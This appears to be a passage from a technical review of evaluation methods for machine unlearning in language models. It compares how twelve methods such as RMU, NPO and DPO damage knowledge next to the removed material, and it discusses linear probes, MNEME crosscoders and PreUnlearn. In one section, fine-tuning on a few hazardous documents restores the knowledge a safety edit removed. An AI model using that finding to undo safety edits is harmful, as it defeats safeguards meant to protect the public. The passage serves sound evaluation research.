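The 0.75 cutoff is a judgement based on the results. Among 65 edits that had changed a model, the ratio was never between 0.66 and 0.85, so any cutoff in that range would have sorted them the same way.

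### Twelve methods on one model

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 unlearning methods on four models. The methods included RMU, NPO, gradient ascent (GA), GD, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are variants of RMU and NPO. RSV disturbs activations, as RMU does, ATU works through text embeddings, and Obliviate combines unlearning with training to preserve other knowledge. LoKU+FILA uses Fisher information to choose its starting weights, and SPUL adds a learned prompt. All the methods except SPUL trained LoRA weights, and none was a closed-form edit.

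The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each group of three values covers forget, adjacent and generic text in that order. The last column gives the fall in accuracy on WMDP and on the adjacent MMLU subjects, as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Method | Class | ΔCoFi (%) | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Accuracy lost (%), forget / adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.21 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 1.6 |
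| Obliviate | No-op | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.93 | 1.1 / 1.1 / 1.7 | 0.6 / 0.0 |
| RSV | No-op | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.23 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | −0.5 / 0.0 |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05 / 6.04 / 0.24 | 10⁴ / 10² / 1.0 | 48.4 / 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 / 6.62 / 0.50 | 10⁵ / 10⁵ / 1.0 | 53.9 / 49.2 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 / 12.24 / 1.85 | 10³¹ / 10³⁰ / 1.1 | 29.4 / 16.4 |
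| SimNPO | Collateral dominant | 6.56 / 11.62 / 2.20 | 10³⁰ / 10²⁹ / 1.1 | 32.0 / 22.9 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 / 17.82 / 0.22 | 10³¹ / 10²⁸ / 1.0 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 14.21 / 14.41 / 12.20 | 10⁴ / 10⁴ / 10³ | 58.9 / 59.0 |
| GA | Globally destructive | 4.17 / 6.86 / 15.26 | 10⁷² / 10⁷⁰ / 10³ | 55.1 / 57.4 |
| GD | Globally destructive | 2.81 / 4.69 / 11.40 | 10⁷² / 10⁷⁰ / 10² | 55.1 / 59.0 |
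| SPUL | Globally destructive | 5.24 / 5.54 / 21.87 | 10³³ / 10³³ / 10²⁹ | 55.1 / 59.0 |

RMU was the only method that was partially localized. It increased perplexity nearly 4,000-fold on forget text and 180-fold on adjacent text. Perplexity on WikiText didn't change, so a developer who measured it only there would have found no damage.

Even RMU's small positive adjacency gap is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for ΔCoFi on forget text (7.05%) and adjacent text (6.04%) overlap. The gap came entirely from cybersecurity, where the values were 8.12% and 6.06%. On biology they were 5.98% and 6.03%, but a separate check of the measure's stability gave 5.66% and 4.81%, so the sign of the biology gap is also uncertain.

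The class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localized on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. A developer therefore has to run TRIAGE on the exact model it plans to release. That takes two to three hours for the three smaller models, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the unlearning itself.

CHess is less informative. It changed by 51.7% on forget text and 43.7% on adjacent text after RMU, but it also changed by 22% to 27% after ATU, which barely altered the model. Much of the change after ATU is probably noise from the random vectors. TRIAGE doesn't use CHess to assign classes.

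### Do internal changes mean damage?

Across the 12 methods, Ataee and Triantafillou found almost no correlation (r = −0.13) between the adjacency gap and the same gap in test scores, which is the accuracy lost on forget questions minus the accuracy lost on adjacent ones. The two should agree if the adjacency gap is a reliable measure of collateral damage. Models edited with Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO seemed selective because they lost more accuracy on forget questions than on adjacent ones, but all four had changed internally at least as much on adjacent text as on the target text.

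With only 12 methods, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.48 would fit these data. A more direct comparison, between ΔCoFi on adjacent text and the accuracy lost on adjacent questions, also gives a weak correlation, about 0.22 when calculated from the table.

The test scores could be part of the problem, since the adjacent ones came from samples of at most 40 questions per subject area. In the sample, RMU's accuracy on adjacent biology fell from 77.5% to 60.0%. On the full question sets, the RMU model answered 107 of 144 college biology questions and 81 of 166 virology questions correctly, compared with 111 and 88 for the nearly unchanged ATU model. The large loss was in computer security, where the RMU model answered 58 of 100 questions correctly and the ATU model 82. But even with the full counts and the ATU model as the baseline, the correlation between the gaps is still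 only about 0.04.

A large internal shift without a matching loss of accuracy could mean that the test missed some damage or that the shift was harmless. Ataee and Triantafillou say they can't tell which from their data. For DPO, the perplexity results suggest that the test missed damage. The model's accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%, but its perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of 10²⁸. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so the DPO model must have been confidently wrong about the next token. It could still pick the right option in many exam questions while being useless for writing or continuing a bioscience paper.

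Perplexity on adjacent text can therefore reveal much of the same damage with far less compute, though each measure misses changes that the other detects. After GA removed facts about fictional authors from Llama-3.1-8B, ΔCoFi was above 11% on both the removed and the retained facts, while perplexity rose by less than half on either. But Obliviate counts as a no-op in the table even though it raised WikiText perplexity by 70%. On a set of news articles, SPUL raised WikiText perplexity to 21 times its original value, while ΔCoFi stayed below 1%.

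ΔCoFi doesn't measure severity either. GD wrecked the model with a shift of 2.81% on forget text, while DPO shifted the model by 17.82% on adjacent text with little effect on exam scores. The measure is more useful for choosing where to test next. It also depends on the texts used, so an edit that affects only an unusual style of prompt could go undetected. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that nobody knows where in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored. Their checks on nearly unchanged models show that TRIAGE didn't produce a false signal there, but they can't confirm that it has found the right location.

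### What relearning adds

Ataee and Triantafillou also fine-tuned 11 of the edited models on 50 documents from the forget text. Across all 11, a larger ΔCoFi on forget text went with more recovery on WMDP (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). They conclude that the internal shift carries information about later training that accuracy alone does not. The scores of the five models that had changed without collapsing suggest a simpler explanation:

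| Method | ΔCoFi on forget text (%) | WMDP accuracy lost (points) | Regained after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Each model regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost, so the size of the loss predicts the recovery almost perfectly. DPO had the largest shift of the five and the smallest recovery. The correlation comes mostly from the no-op models, which had little to regain. The three globally destructive models that were fine-tuned regained at most 1.2 points, but it would already have been clear from ordinary MMLU scores that they were broken.

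Fine-tuning the RMU model on hazardous documents also restored its harmless knowledge. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 77.5% on the adjacent biology sample and from 50% to 75% on the computer security sample, exactly matching the original scores. This fast recovery again suggests that the knowledge had been suppressed, although the samples are small.

### Linear probes

A linear probe offers a way to look for lost knowledge without training the edited model. It is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer as input. To test virology, for example, a tester could run the model on true and false statements such as "influenza is an RNA virus" and "influenza is a DNA virus". If h is the activation vector at the end of a statement, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

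p = 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

The tester trains only w and b, not the model's weights, and then measures the probe's accuracy on statements about other facts. Suppose the model now does no better than guessing on virology questions, but the probe still correctly classifies 90% of statements as true or false. The activations then still contain information about the answers, and the edit has probably damaged the model's ability to use it. Ataee and Triantafillou cite earlier work in which probing revealed content from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

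It helps to test the edited model with both the probe trained on the original model and a new one. For example, the original model might encode whether a statement is true (t = 1) or false (t = −1) along two perpendicular directions, r and s, so that h = t(r + s). If a projection then removes r, a probe that reads only r outputs zero for every statement, but a new probe can learn to recover t from s. When the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information has survived, but later layers may not be able to use it because they were trained on its original form.

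A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or even that it has stored the fact. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 500 statements, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training statements isn't evidence of stored knowledge. The probe can also score well on new statements when the model has stored no virology, if the true statements tend to be longer or contain more technical terms. Running the same probe on a network with random weights gives a useful baseline, because any accuracy it reaches there must come from the text itself.

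A failed probe doesn't prove that the edit erased the knowledge either. The tester may have used too few examples, or the information may be at another layer or token position. It may also be in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, if a statement is true when two activation values have the same sign and false when they have opposite signs, no weighted sum of the two values separates true statements from false ones. For collateral damage, the comparison with the original model matters more than the probe's absolute accuracy. A drop in accuracy on virology but not on unrelated subjects would be a reason to test virology more thoroughly.

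### Finding affected subjects without a test

TRIAGE and linear probes require the tester to choose a subject first. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, describe a method that starts from general text and produces a list of subjects that an edit may have affected. The method, MNEME, works in four steps:

1. Run the original and edited models on the same text, about 200 million tokens from The Pile (a large mixed collection) or from real chatbot conversations, and record the activations at layer 14.
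2. Train a crosscoder, a network that breaks both models' activations into a shared set of roughly 100,000 features, with only about 100 active at a time.
3. Find the features that are much stronger in one model than in the other.
4. Have a language model read the texts that activate each of those features most, describe what they have in common, and reduce the description to a subject label such as "religion".

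The crosscoder has one encoder but a separate decoder for each model. It reconstructs the original model's activations as zD₁ and the edited model's as zD₂, where z is a list of feature strengths, and training minimises their total squared error. Row j of each decoder is the vector that feature j contributes in that model. If the row for a chemistry feature has length 1.0 in D₁ and 0.1 in D₂, the edit has nearly removed the feature.

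Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models and compared the subjects MNEME flagged as affected with the MMLU subjects on which the models had actually got worse. MNEME was 96% accurate for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for Llama-3-8B, while random choice was 47% accurate. GPT-4o, which guessed the affected subjects from a description of the edit, also did much worse than MNEME.

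These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large a loss counted as damage or how many subjects had declined. If few had, a method that never flagged any subject would also score well. More detail is available for a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which was tested on the subjects in MMLU-Pro. MNEME's accuracy was 92.2%, and 91.5% of the subjects it flagged had declined, but it found only 63.0% of those that had. Every subject flagged by the random baseline had also declined, which would be very unlikely unless nearly all the candidates had. The baselines and MNEME may therefore not have been tested on the same list of subjects.

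MNEME was also sometimes less accurate than GPT-4o's guesses. When harmless instruction training had weakened a model's safety, MNEME identified the relevant features with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for GPT-4o. According to the paper's abstract, retraining on texts that strongly activate the affected features can partly reverse the damage, but the paper gives no results for this.

Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds correlations, not causes, and that general text may contain too little about a rare subject to reveal a change in how the model handles it. An edit confined to layers after the 14th would not change the activations at layer 14, so a tester would have to place the crosscoder at a layer after the edit. MNEME's list is most useful for suggesting behavioural tests, particularly on subjects that no benchmark covers.

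### Predicting damage before the edit

MNEME finds side effects after an edit. Su and colleagues tried to predict them beforehand with PreUnlearn, from measurements of the texts. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each, and unlearned each set separately. They repeated this with two models and three training methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

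With all three methods, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same area, and least on distant subjects. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B multiplied perplexity by 4.97, 3.49 and 2.31 respectively in the models that Su and colleagues also tested with questions. To compare leakage between stronger and weaker edits, they divide the change on the evaluation text by the change on the forget text:

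leakage = log(perplexity ratio on evaluation text) / log(perplexity ratio on forget text)

A value of 0 means that the damage was limited to the forget set, and 1 means that it was equally large on the evaluation text. The averages above correspond to about 0.78 for the same area and 0.52 for distant subjects.

PreUnlearn predicts this leakage from 80 features of the two sets of text. The features include the length and variety of the passages and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. That distance was the strongest single predictor, with closer sets suffering more leakage. The researchers trained three kinds of regression model on nine subject areas, leaving out one area at a time, and also tested them on the tenth. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average:

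| Model and unlearning method | Best R², areas left out in turn | Best R², tenth area | Worst R², tenth area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

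The best values are somewhat optimistic, because a developer can't know in advance which regression model will do best on a new subject. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the two tree-based models did better when each area was left out in turn, but the simplest model, ridge regression, did best on the tenth area.

As a baseline, Su and colleagues predicted leakage on Llama from the position of the average embeddings alone. Using the full set of features instead raised the rank correlation with actual leakage from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but not for UNDIAL (0.60 versus 0.59). These correlations conflict with others in the same paper, which reports 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models under what seems to be the same procedure. How well PreUnlearn ranks risks is therefore less certain than its R² values suggest.

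PreUnlearn also takes a lot of preparation. Su and colleagues trained the predictor on 90 completed unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. That much work makes sense for a company that handles many removal requests, but not for one that plans a single safety edit. The predictor estimates leakage relative to the strength of the forgetting, so a developer needs to know how strong the edit will be to estimate the total damage. Su and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to methods such as RMU, and they didn't test closed-form edits.

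Similar texts don't always depend on the same weights. Ataee and Triantafillou found the weights with the highest Fisher values for each set of text in unedited models, then counted how many the sets shared. For the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, forget and adjacent text consistently shared more of these weights than forget and generic text did. For a benchmark built from a series of novels, the forget and adjacent passages were the most similar in meaning of any tested, but they shared only a few more weights than forget and generic text did on Llama-3.1-8B, and no more on Zephyr-7B. When NPO removed the forget passages from Llama, ΔCoFi was 13.29% on those passages and only 0.03% on the adjacent ones.

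Text similarity alone would have led a developer to expect much more spillover in that case. The overlap check takes less than an hour for a whole benchmark and needs no earlier unlearning runs, so a developer could use it alongside text similarity to decide which subjects to test or protect. But the evidence for it covers only eight combinations of model and benchmark, and Ataee and Triantafillou advise against using the check to pass or fail an edit.
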